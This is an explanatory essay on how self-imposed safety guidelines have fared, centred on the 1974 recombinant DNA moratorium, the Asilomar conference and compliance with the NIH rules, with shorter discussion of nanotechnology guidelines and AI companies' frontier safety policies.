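# How self-imposed guidelines from advocates of speculative technologies have aged

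## What are self-imposed guidelines, and how can one tell whether they worked?

Self-imposed guidelines are rules that the people developing or promoting a technology write for themselves, and that have no legal force when written. Social scientists usually study them as self-regulation, which Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, defined as providing public goods beyond what the law requires. Much of that research concerns established industries with visible harms, such as factory emissions. A smaller group of guidelines covers technologies that barely existed, or did not exist at all, when the guidelines were written, and dangers that nobody had yet observed.

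Such cases are rare. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021) lists only six past efforts that seem even somewhat similar to AI development. Three communities matter most here, because each expected a transformative technology and wrote rules for it before any government did: molecular biologists in the 1970s, advocates of molecular nanotechnology around 2000, and AI researchers and companies since 2001.

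### Three communities and what they feared

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy it. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford made such a molecule using DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause cancer. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, worried that the tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut as well as in laboratories, and Berg suspended the work. Others feared that ordinary bacteria might acquire toxins or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 a committee under Berg published a letter asking for a pause. In February 1975 an international conference at Asilomar, in California, recommended that research go ahead under strict rules, and in July 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the work, issued detailed guidelines.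 The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the chronology.

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, K. Eric Drexler set out molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build products atom by atom with programmable molecular machines he called assemblers. The proposal raised fears of "gray goo," assemblers that would copy themselves without limit and consume every living thing as raw material. In February 1999, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded with Christine Peterson, held a workshop in Monterey, California, to draft safety rules, although nobody had yet built an assembler. Version 3.7 of its *Foresight Guidelines* followed in 2000. The drafters cited the NIH rules as evidence that people can usefully prepare in advance, but they had far less to regulate than the biologists did. Khushf (2004), in *The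 Ethics of Nanotechnology*, counted one company, Zyvex, whose stated goal was to make assemblers.

The AI case also began with people who had nothing to regulate. *Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gave the background to a set of guidelines from the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that worried about machines much more intelligent than people and without any goodwill towards them. Later guidelines came from companies that could build advanced AI. OpenAI published a charter in 2018. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety policy, which is a company's published set of rules for testing and safeguarding its strongest models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), eleven other companies have since adopted something similar. Some dangers in the companies' documents, such as a model that helps an amateur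 make a biological weapon, are much more immediate than those of 2001.

### Why write rules for oneself?

Worry about harm is part of the answer, and Berg's seems to have been sincere, since he stopped his work at Stanford well before asking anyone else to stop. But there were usually other motives too. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, describes how the law professor Roger Dworkin explained to the scientists on the last night of the conference what they might owe if their experiments hurt someone. The talk frightened them and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day.

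Many of them, in all three communities, also wanted to keep outside regulators away. The Foresight drafters proposed "self-imposed controls" as the alternative to "reflexive, or poorly informed controls" from outside. Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) objected to a passage in Yudkowsky's book predicting that any AI regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". *Self‐Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) gives an economic model of this behaviour, in which organising politically is costly for consumers, so firms can deter them from organising by restraining themselves a little first.

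Experimental evidence suggests that the tactic can work. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) asked voters, activists and government officials how much they supported strict environmental laws, such as a ban on plastic food packaging. The researchers then described voluntary measures by companies and asked again. Some measures were deep (packaging with 70% recycled content) and others shallow (30%), and either all companies or only half took part. Malhotra (2019) reported that in simulations based on the answers, supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases if companies did nothing, 4% if the whole industry adopted deep measures, and 16% if the whole industry adopted shallow ones. The shallow measures therefore reduced the supporters' success rate by about four fifths as much as the deep ones did. These results come from simulations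 rather than actual votes, and packaging is very different from gene splicing or AI. Still, an industry that mainly wants to avoid regulation has a reason to get many companies to sign a weak rule, and anyone who judges the rule by the number of signatures will be misled.

Reputation is another reason for firms to act together. Lenox describes industry self-regulation as collective action to improve the whole industry's standing. Berg thought the biologists had earned a good deal of public trust by being open, and would have lost it if someone else had raised the alarm against them.

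Some groups that write guidelines for themselves want those guidelines to shape the law. The Foresight group hoped that its guidelines would eventually become specific enough to serve as the basis of an enforceable legal framework. Anthropic (2026) listed influence on legislation among the original aims of its policy. It also aimed to make safeguards a condition of launching a model, so that its growing staff would take them seriously. The wish to shape legislation is in tension with the wish to forestall regulation, although the Foresight text contains both. Mixed motives don't settle whether a rule is any good, since scientists who write a rule to placate Congress may still have to give up experiments under it.

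### Kinds of rule

Some guidelines are much easier to break, and to be caught breaking, than others.

A *moratorium* is an agreed temporary halt to a defined kind of work. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment, one of which joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Anyone who published such an experiment the following month would clearly have breached the moratorium.

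A *design rule* limits how people may build a technology. One of Foresight's design rules is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. An engineer can check a design against this rule only after the design exists.

A *general principle* states an attitude or an aim. For example, the same document recommends conducting nanotechnology research "with due regard to existing principles of ecological and public health". A laboratory is unlikely to admit to doing otherwise, and an outsider would find it hard to prove that it had.

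A *founding promise* is a commitment an organisation makes early on about how it will behave later, when it has more to lose. In its charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another safety-conscious project if it shared OpenAI's values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI defined this as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

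An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated measure if a model reaches a stated level of ability, known as a capability threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model can walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must ensure that consumers cannot easily get such help from it, and must wait if the safeguards are not ready. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about when the danger will come, or whether it will come at all, can make the same promise, since sceptics expect it to require little more than some testing.

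The kinds overlap. OpenAI's promise is also conditional, but it depends on a rival's progress, not on an ability the company can test for in its own model.

### Four tests

"Did it work?" is too vague a question to ask of all these guidelines. For Asilomar, Grace asks separately whether the scientists achieved their immediate aims, whether they averted the harm, and whether they would have averted it if the danger had been real. Four tests are more convenient for comparing three technologies.

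**Adoption** means that someone able to build the technology accepted the rule. Endorsements from philosophers, futurists or worried members of the public do not count, however many there are. Acceptance under pressure is enough, so a biologist who followed the NIH guidelines only because funding depended on them still adopted them.

Another test is whether the rule made anyone forgo, delay or alter something they would otherwise have done. Berg and colleagues warned that compliance would mean the "postponement or possibly abandonment" of some worthwhile experiments. A company that writes down its existing practice as policy can pass the test of adoption on the first day without passing this one. The best evidence is a dated decision, such as one to shelve a planned experiment. A developer's own statement that the rules "shaped" its work is weaker evidence.

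**Durability.** A rule is durable if it survives its first serious conflict with the interests of the people who wrote it. Age alone shows little, since a rule can last for decades if nobody has a reason to break it. Revising a rule doesn't necessarily mean it failed. The NIH guidelines allowed for revision, and the NIH loosened them as researchers gained experience and found the dangers to be minimal. Loosening a rule because compliance has become expensive is different. Anthropic lists four versions of its policy that took effect between February and May 2026. The number of versions doesn't show which kind of revision each was, so one has to look at what changed and the reason the company gave.

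The test of **fit** is whether the rule addressed the danger that actually appeared. Authors have the least control over this test, because it depends on how well they guessed. Grace concludes that the dangers Asilomar set out to avert were close to non-existent. The scientists could still have been right to take precautions, because a small chance of a catastrophe can justify them even though most such precautions turn out to be unnecessary. Some of the biologists' precautions also taught basic laboratory safety to newcomers who had never learned to handle microbes. A design rule for a machine that nobody builds is less likely to have such a side benefit.

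### What the evidence cannot show

Two difficulties affect all four tests, and an invented case shows them better than a real one. Suppose four companies are developing aircraft that make clouds rain. Fearing floods, they sign a rule that all four will ground their aircraft for a year if any trial raises rainfall in a neighbouring valley by more than a fifth. Ten years pass without a flood.

In one version of the story, the technique turns out to be weak, and no trial ever raises rainfall by more than 5%. The companies can truthfully say that they never broke their promise, but their record would be the same if they had privately intended to ignore it. This is an untested rule, meaning that the situation it covers never arose, so nobody kept it or broke it and it deserves neither credit nor blame for durability.

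In another version, a trial in the sixth year raises rainfall by a quarter. All four companies ground their aircraft and lose a season's contracts, and there is still no flood. The rule has now passed the tests of adoption, cost and durability, but it may not have prevented a flood. The year may have been dry, or the insurers may have been about to ground the aircraft anyway. A comparison with a fifth company across the border, which never signed and flew all year, would help. If its valley didn't flood either, the rule probably made little difference. If it did flood, the four companies have a decent argument that stopping prevented floods in their own area.

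Voluntary programmes often lack data on businesses that didn't join, which makes their effects hard to judge. In *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, Coglianese examined Performance Track, a voluntary scheme that the US Environmental Protection Agency ran for businesses. The agency never collected data on pollution trends among businesses outside the scheme, so it could never show that the scheme had caused any improvement among its members. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, drawing on a wider set of case studies, judges the environmental effectiveness of such approaches "often questionable". That seems a reasonable starting point for self-imposed rules in general, with the burden of proof on whoever says a particular one worked.

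It can also be unclear whether a rule has been tested. Testing the rain-makers' promise depends on somebody keeping rain gauges in the valley. OpenAI suggested that its promise to step aside would typically apply when the rival project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years, which nobody can measure directly. Euronews (2026) reported that the company no longer makes this promise. An outsider would struggle to prove whether the promise ever came due. If-then commitments were meant to be more exact, but Anthropic found that some of its models had clearly approached a threshold, and its staff remained unsure whether the models had crossed it.

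Even if a danger is real and the profession obeys a rule, the rule's value remains uncertain. Grace imagines that organisms escape from a laboratory about once a month and that strict procedures halve the rate. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the procedures have halved the problem. If it destroys civilisation, they have delayed the destruction by about a month. Grace also warns about the choice of examples. The measures around Asilomar mostly achieved their immediate aims, but perhaps that is to be expected, since people picked them out afterwards because they had been important. A call for a pause that every laboratory ignored would be much harder to find today.

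## Did biologists stop when they asked one another to in 1974?

Biologists probably did stop a fairly narrow set of experiments for about seven months. Much of the testimony comes from the people who asked for the pause, which weakens it as evidence, but some comes from people who disliked the pause.

### The experiment that Berg and Mertz dropped

Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Berg's laboratory, planned the experiment with the tumour virus SV40. She wanted to join the virus's DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and put the hybrid into *E. coli*. The bacteria would make many copies, and she could then return altered pieces of the virus to mammalian cells to learn what its genes did. In *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Yi (2025) reconstructs the plan from Mertz's letters and a 1977 interview.

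In June 1971 Mertz described it at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object. SV40 could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and he feared that gut bacteria carrying its genes might spread cancer. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) quotes Pollack calling the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

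The evidence of danger was thin. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and by 1973 nobody had seen a change in their cancer rates. But laboratories were careless. Researchers still sucked up cultures by mouth through pipettes plugged with cotton, and when Berg had his staff tested for antibodies to SV40, all of them had been exposed.

Berg saw no real danger at first. That summer he lectured on the work in Sicily, where, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, about eighty people argued until midnight about the hazards of genetic engineering. He also consulted virologists at the NIH, and by winter he had suspended the experiment. Mertz had told him she would not continue with it anyway. In June 1972 she made the hybrid by a much easier method, which she had helped discover, and then destroyed it in a steriliser instead of putting it into bacteria.

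Yi thinks Mertz had a real chance of being the first to demonstrate gene cloning. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, did it in March 1973 with plasmids that carried no viral genes, and Yi argues that the suspension at Berg's laboratory gave them the chance to do it first.

### Two letters

Boyer described the work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small research meeting in New Hampshire. He and Cohen had used an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends on any DNA it cuts, so pieces from different organisms join easily. On the last morning the participants discussed the hazards for about half an hour and voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In what appears to be a draft of the letter, Singer and Söll (1973), who chaired the conference, wrote that certain hybrid molecules "are potentially hazardous", but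 the version *Science* printed in September has "may prove hazardous".

The Gordon letter asked for a committee to study the problem and recommend guidelines if necessary, but it didn't ask anyone to defer any experiments. By October, John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had worked with Cohen and Boyer to put frog DNA into *E. coli*, and the bacteria had copied it.

Berg became chairman of the academy's committee, while other scientists kept asking for the materials to make hybrids themselves. In Time's *DOOMSDAY*, Berg recalls his shock that some of them planned the tumour-virus experiment he had dropped. *An Absolute Good?* (2025), an article in the history magazine Distillations for the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar meeting, reports that Berg found many callers hadn't thought about the hazards at all.

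The committee met for one day in April 1974 and published its letter in July. The two types of experiment that *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* asked scientists to defer were these:

- **Type 1:** making new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have. This type also covered new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless the combination already existed in nature.
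- **Type 2:** joining DNA from any animal virus, whether or not it caused cancer, to a plasmid or to other viral DNA that can copy itself.

The committee was more lenient about joining other animal DNA to plasmids or bacterial viruses. It asked scientists to weigh such plans carefully, because many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses. Morrow's frog experiment would therefore still have been allowed. The committee also asked the NIH to set up an advisory body, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. Grace reports that the committee kept the list of deferred experiments short partly so that others would be more likely to accept it.

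Cohen and Boyer were not on the original committee. When Cohen learned that it had met without any plasmid specialists, he threatened to write his own letter, and Berg invited him to sign the committee's instead. Boyer signed too. Their support mattered a good deal for adoption because the eleven signatories now included the two people best able to do the experiments.

### Who held back

The clearest case outside the committee is Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama. In August 1974 he sent hundreds of copies of a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop his Type 1 experiments and not to start any of Type 2. He thought parts of the request were too weak. David Baltimore, one of the signatories, set aside polio studies that used the new technique, according to Distillations. That summer, France's state research agency imposed a similar pause through its grant reviews.

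James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed the letter but came to despise the moratorium, and soon thought himself a "jackass" for signing. Grace quotes him recalling that he was depressed around the time of Asilomar because he couldn't see when his laboratory would be able to start its experiments. His description of the pause as a real obstacle is useful evidence because he had no reason to make it look good.

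It is harder to establish whether everyone complied. The National Library of Medicine describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Grace makes the same claim, based on a 2004 article in which Berg used the same two words. Berg was well placed to hear of a breach, but he had also organised the pause, and nobody inspected laboratories.

Another agreement from the same years gives some reason to doubt that they did. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, had hybrid viruses that other laboratories wanted, and he worried about the viruses' safety. The NIH came to share such viruses only with scientists who signed a memorandum of understanding about the hazards. Fredrickson, who later directed the NIH, says that a number of the signers, who worked in much the same field as the biologists asked to stop in 1974, failed to live up to it.

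The moratorium was probably easier to police than Lewis's memorandum, because a published paper would have revealed a breach. But someone who did the experiment quietly and held back the paper until the spring would have been hard to catch. So there is good evidence that particular people delayed work they had planned or begun, but only fair evidence that nobody cheated.

### A patent filed during the pause

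Preparations to commercialize recombinant DNA continued while the experiments were paused. In May 1974 the *New York Times* reported on the frog experiment and on the prospect of bacteria that would make insulin. Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, read the article and persuaded a hesitant Cohen that the university should seek a patent. Cohen submitted his description of the invention on 24 June, about a month before the publication of the moratorium letter he had signed. In November, shortly before the legal deadline, Stanford applied on behalf of Cohen and Boyer for a patent covering the basic techniques of recombinant DNA.

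None of this broke the moratorium, which concerned experiments and did not mention patents. It still made several people involved uneasy. Morrow and Robert Helling, who had co-written the key papers, refused to sign statements that they were not co-inventors. Morrow asked how anyone could patent methods developed mainly with NIH money. In February 1975, two weeks before the Asilomar meeting, Reimers reported to a Stanford administrator on how other scientists might see a university that filed for a patent while advising everyone else to "go slow".

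Stanford defended the patent by arguing that it could improve safety, because the university could control who used the technique. Reimers did not push this argument very far. In a letter to the NIH, he conceded that the main protection against misuse was scientists' own restraint. Cohen said he would not profit personally, and later said that Stanford would require industrial licensees to follow the NIH's rules.

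Yi reports that Berg feared publicity about the patent would derail the discussion of safety, and most researchers in the field did not learn of it until after Asilomar. When Helling raised it with Cohen at the meeting, Cohen refused to discuss it. Any university might have filed for the patent. The secrecy is more troubling than the filing because the scientists at Asilomar were judging one another's motives without knowing that two of the moratorium's signatories stood to be named on a patent for the whole technique.

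### Why a halt was feasible

The field was small enough that Berg could gather much of the world's leading expertise by inviting about 150 people to one conference centre. Many of those invited had trained in the same few laboratories, and the signatories were prominent enough that ignoring them would have been embarrassing. Martin Rees, the British astronomer, has suggested that agreement would be harder to reach now because there is more competition and commercial pressure.

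They also shared funders, since the NIH supported some European laboratories as well as American ones. Grace notes that American scientists complied with the moratorium without any enforcement, so the shared funding mattered less then than it did once the NIH attached rules to its grants. In France, however, the funder did impose the pause.

Perhaps the most important condition was that the request was small. Scientists had to defer two types of experiment and could carry on with plenty of other work. The deferral was formally open-ended, lasting until someone had evaluated the hazards or found a way to contain them, but scientists could expect a meeting in early 1975. Watson had suggested announcing a meeting, in part to limit the delay. For a biologist who thought the fears were silly, waiting until February was much easier than giving up a line of research for good.

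### Four days at Asilomar

The meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 90 of the scientists were American and 60 came from twelve other countries, including five from the Soviet Union. Berg chose the final list. A few people came from companies, including General Electric and the drug maker Searle, and sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

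The participants' expertise was lopsided. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with real epidemics, asked the members of one working group to raise their hands if they had handled epidemic bacteria. They admitted rather sheepishly that they had too little experience. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, thought the meeting lacked ecologists. Nobody represented laboratory technicians or people who lived near the laboratories.

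By the second day Watson was calling for an end to the moratorium without the proposed restrictions, and Maxine Singer asked him what had changed in six months. To break the deadlock, Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted *biological containment*, in which researchers could use bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. This would add to *physical containment*, which keeps microbes in with filters and air locks. A group of specialists stayed up that night designing a safer virus for carrying DNA.

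The lawyers spoke on the third evening. Roger Dworkin warned the scientists about what they might owe to anyone they injured, covering negligence, strict liability (which can apply even to someone who has taken care) and workers' compensation. He added that the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over their research. This seems to have particularly alarmed them, since it came up several more times that evening. The organisers then worked through the night on a statement.

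*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment, matched to each experiment's estimated risk. Minimal-risk experiments required only ordinary good practice, such as wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench. Low risk added a ban on pipetting by mouth, and safety cabinets for work that might throw droplets into the air. Moderate risk required gloves, laboratories kept at lower air pressure than their surroundings, and weakened bacteria and plasmids. For high risk, researchers would need air locks, showers on leaving, and treatment of all air and waste.

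| Kind of experiment | Letter of July 1974 | Statement of 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding antibiotic resistance to bacteria that cause human disease | Defer, if the resistance is new to the strain | Moderate or high containment |
| Copying toxin genes in bacteria | Defer, if new to the strain | Defer |
| Joining animal-virus DNA to bacterial plasmids | Defer | Usually moderate containment with weakened bacteria |
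| Copying DNA from mammals or birds in bacteria | Weigh carefully | Moderate containment with weakened bacteria |
| Copying DNA from frogs and other cold-blooded animals | Weigh carefully | Usually low containment |
| Copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes | No separate rule | Defer |
| Growing more than 10 litres of bacteria able to make harmful products | No separate rule | Defer |

The statement therefore loosened some restrictions and tightened others. The tumour-virus work that had first raised concern could now go ahead, but only with weakened bacteria that scientists still had to develop and test. Research on mammalian DNA, which the 1974 letter had left to each scientist's judgement, now required weakened bacteria too. Even the bans on experiments in the "defer" rows were provisional, imposed because no existing laboratory or weakened microbe seemed safe enough.

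The organisers expected to lose a vote and had hoped to avoid one. When Berg called for a show of hands, shortly before lunch on the last day, only four or five people opposed the statement, including Watson, Cohen and Kourilsky. Cohen protested that he couldn't support wording he hadn't seen, and later said that people had been afraid to speak their minds. Anderson voted in favour even though he thought the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad". The vote probably overstates how far they agreed. A new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the next day, and the full NIH Guidelines followed in 1976.

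### A technical answer to a public question?

Admirers regard all this as a model of responsible science. Harold Green, a lawyer who spoke on the first day, told the participants that their pause would be a moral precedent. Half a century later, Distillations called the halt an "unprecedented show of allegiance" that scientists have not repeated.

Criticism began before the meeting ended. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. Alexander Capron, another of the lawyers, told them, "This group is not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments". He thought society should make that decision.

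An exchange at an earlier Asilomar conference on tumour viruses, in January 1973, illustrates Capron's point. Francis Black of Yale said that the lives cancer research would save might justify five or ten deaths. Watson answered that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the work. More data about *E. coli* would help to estimate the number of deaths, but it couldn't settle who was entitled to accept them on behalf of strangers. The scientists were also biased judges of the estimates. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that their colleagues tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's risky.

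Baltimore had announced at the opening session that the meeting would not discuss the genetic engineering of humans or the use of gene splicing in weapons. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but decided against it after he proposed to talk about eugenics and who should control research. Yi, also writing for the anniversary, says the meeting omitted commerce too, and quotes a participant who later complained that Asilomar did "little or nothing" about the effect of big business on universities.

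Berg and Baltimore have defended the narrow agenda. They thought the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions, and that biologists had no special competence in ethics and no control over germ warfare. Their defence is fair if the aim was to reach agreement. The meeting nearly failed to agree even on which experiments needed which laboratory, and it would hardly have settled a debate about eugenics in the time available. Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy and one of the meeting's main critics, admits that a more open process might have lost control of the issues.

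It is a weaker defence of leaving out weapons, because some experts at the meeting thought weapons were the larger danger. The working group on plasmids wrote that military applications had "perhaps the greatest potential for biohazards" and urged governments to ban them by treaty. Baltimore later wrote to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to ask whether the existing convention on biological weapons covered such work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that its weapons researchers had used recombinant DNA techniques to engineer microbes, including antibiotic-resistant ones.

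## Who obeyed the recombinant DNA rules, and why were they relaxed?

Nearly everyone bound by the rules appears to have followed them, and so did most companies, which were free to ignore them. Investigators confirmed only two breaches between 1976 and 1980. The NIH began loosening the rules after two and a half years, mainly because the dangers had come to look very small, although many scientists and companies also badly wanted the rules loosened.

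### From a show of hands to a condition of funding

The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee spent more than a year turning the Asilomar statement into detailed rules, and argued over three drafts. In February 1976 a second committee, with added advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment, discussed the proposal in public. Donald Fredrickson, the director of the NIH, issued the NIH Guidelines on 23 June without waiting for the environmental review that federal law normally requires first. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) says one reason for the hurry was to encourage scientists outside the agency's authority to accept the rules too. It also concedes that the hazards were speculative and that confidence in the precautions rested essentially on scientists' judgement.

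*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes two ratings for each permitted experiment with *E. coli*, one for the laboratory and one for the bacteria. The bacteria were versions of K-12, a strain that biologists had kept in laboratories since the 1920s and that does not usually settle in the human gut.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard good practice for handling microbes, by trained staff |
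| P2 | Added procedures and equipment to limit accidental escape |
| P3 | Stricter measures, including safety cabinets and lower air pressure than in the rest of the building |
| P4 | An isolated facility built for maximum containment |
| EK1 | Ordinary K-12, with plasmids that cannot transfer themselves to other bacteria |
| EK2 | Bacteria or plasmids so weakened that at most one in 100 million would keep the new DNA alive outside special laboratory conditions |
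| EK3 | An EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates |

The director had to certify each EK2 or EK3 system before anyone could use it. By January 1977 he had certified three EK2 systems, and nobody had submitted an EK3 system.

Suppose a biologist wanted to find a rat gene by cutting up all of a rat's DNA, putting the fragments into *E. coli* and searching through the bacteria. In 1976 this "shotgun" experiment required P3 and EK2. The committee considered shotgun experiments relatively risky because the fragments might include unknown genes, such as those of a hidden virus. A biologist who first purified the desired fragment to 99%, and had evidence that it carried no harmful genes, could go down one level on either scale. After isolating the right bacteria and showing that they were harmless, the biologist could continue at P2 and EK1.

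The same experiment with human DNA required either P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3. Since no EK3 system existed, only the few laboratories with P4 facilities could do it.

NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* acknowledged that these rules were stricter than the ones the scientists had voted for. For most experiments with animal viruses, for example, the NIH required P4 instead of moderate containment, at least until someone produced an EK3 system. It also banned anyone from releasing an organism with recombinant DNA into the environment. Britain drew up its own rules the same year and did not ban any experiment outright.

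The scientist in charge of a project was mainly responsible for following the rules. Each institution needed a biohazard committee, later called an institutional biosafety committee, to check its equipment and facilities. The NIH could not fine anyone, but it could withhold a grant, which was a serious threat to most academic biologists. By early 1977 the National Science Foundation, NASA, the Department of Defense and the federal energy research agency had said they would apply the same rules to their own grantees.

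Some scientists thought the NIH was the wrong agency to regulate recombinant DNA research. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, the biochemist Erwin Chargaff saw an irreconcilable conflict of interest because the NIH also funded most of the research.

### Insulin, a late form and two patients

The best-known breach happened while a group at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) was racing Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard, among others, to clone the insulin gene. The UCSF group wanted to use pBR322, a plasmid from Herbert Boyer's laboratory that was easier to work with than the certified ones. In January 1977 the NIH committee provisionally approved pBR322 but wanted more data before the director certified it.

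Boyer telephoned the news to his laboratory. A colleague there told Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months, and Ullrich started cloning. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the federal bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan accepts that Ullrich did not at first know that approval was different from certification.

On 4 February the group learned that it was in breach of the rules. It made no new clones but kept growing and examining the ones it had, and on 2 March Ullrich confirmed that he had the insulin gene, the first mammalian gene to be cloned. Later that month William Rutter, the head of the department, telephoned the deputy director of the NIH. Rutter testified years later that he had meant to convey the fact but "not to create a need to disclose". Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. The group announced its success in May. It said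 it had used pMB9, a plasmid the NIH had certified in April, and did not mention the breach.

The head of the NIH's recombinant DNA office apparently heard about it only in September, when a reporter from *Science* called him. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were asking how the Californians had worked so fast under the rules, when a Harvard group was taking much longer on similar experiments. The Senate held a hearing in November, but the university and the NIH decided to take no further action.

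Eighteen years later, a patent dispute between the university and the drug company Eli Lilly made the breach look much worse. The judge found that the group had knowingly broken the rules after 4 February, had kept purified DNA from the forbidden work, and had published data from it as if they came from pMB9. Gilbert, the old rival, testified for Lilly, which is a reason for some caution, but the judge also had laboratory notebooks and letters as evidence. Howard Goodman, one of the laboratory directors, had been negotiating with Genentech, the company Boyer had co-founded. His notes of a call to Genentech on 15 March 1977 read, "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." The judge decided that the university could not enforce the patent, but an appeals court later reversed that decision because a breach of NIH rules did not affect whether the invention deserved a patent.

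The rules still hindered the group's research. Rutter said the group had delayed its work while waiting for a better plasmid, and Ullrich had to destroy the bacteria he had made. But neither the delay nor the destruction made the research safer. Tests finished in May 1977 found that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest combinations available, and the director certified it in July. Cook-Deegan considers pMB9, the permitted plasmid, the less safe of the two. The committee met about four times a year, and between meetings its list of approved materials could fall behind the evidence.

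In the Harvard case, Charles Thomas, of the medical school, had sat on the committee that developed the rules and openly considered the dangers imaginary. A graduate student reported that Thomas was doing P3 experiments in a P2 laboratory. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, then asked the NIH for his records, and the NIH found that it had no signed agreement covering the work. Dahl (1977) reported in *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds From Professor Who Filed Late Form* that Thomas had missed the form's 15 November deadline, and that in December the NIH stopped him from spending his grant on recombinant DNA.

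Investigators at Harvard and the NIH found no breach of the safety rules. Hays reports in *NIH Restores Funding to Former Harvard Scientist* that Thomas regained full use of the $112,000 grant in June 1978, after he had moved to California. An NIH official called the affair "just a problem involving a piece of paper". Thomas lost about half a year of recombinant DNA work over a late form, while the group that had used a forbidden plasmid received no penalty.

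Martin Cline's breach was much more serious. In July 1980 Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), tried to treat two young women with thalassemia, an inherited blood disease, by giving them back their own cells with added genes. He treated one in Jerusalem and the other in Naples. UCLA's ethics board had been considering a similar proposal from him for 14 months, and all four of its outside experts had called the experiment premature. The board rejected the proposal the day after he finished in Naples.

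Cline had promised the Israeli hospital and told both patients that he would not use recombinant DNA, but he did. When an NIH ethicist telephoned to ask about rumours, Cline denied doing the experiments. The *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. For three years, he had to attach the NIH's report on his conduct to applications for money or permission to do similar research. He had also broken the rules on experiments with human subjects, which Cook-Deegan regards as the more serious offence.

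Routine NIH checks uncovered none of the three cases. One came to light through a reporter, another through a graduate student and a campaign group, and the third through gossip among blood specialists. The two confirmed breaches are therefore a minimum. The UCSF and Harvard cases also drew attention because they involved famous institutions, and a similar lapse at an obscure laboratory might never have made the news.

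### Why companies went along

*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a brief for Congress, reported that most companies had decided to comply voluntarily. This is difficult to check because companies did not have to report their recombinant DNA work to the government. A 1980 Senate bill would have required this, but Congress did not act on it.

At least one large company had stopped work before there were federal rules. Irving Johnson of Eli Lilly, which later sold the first human insulin made by bacteria, recalled that the company halted its experiments until after Asilomar.

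Companies had several reasons to cooperate. They depended on university scientists whom the rules did bind, and Stanford intended to make compliance a condition of licensing the basic technique. A company that ignored the accepted precautions would also have had a weak defense if an employee fell ill and sued. Drug companies needed the Food and Drug Administration to approve their products, and in December 1978 the agency announced plans to propose its own regulations for recombinant DNA. Above all, Congress might have imposed harsher rules if companies had openly flouted the existing ones.

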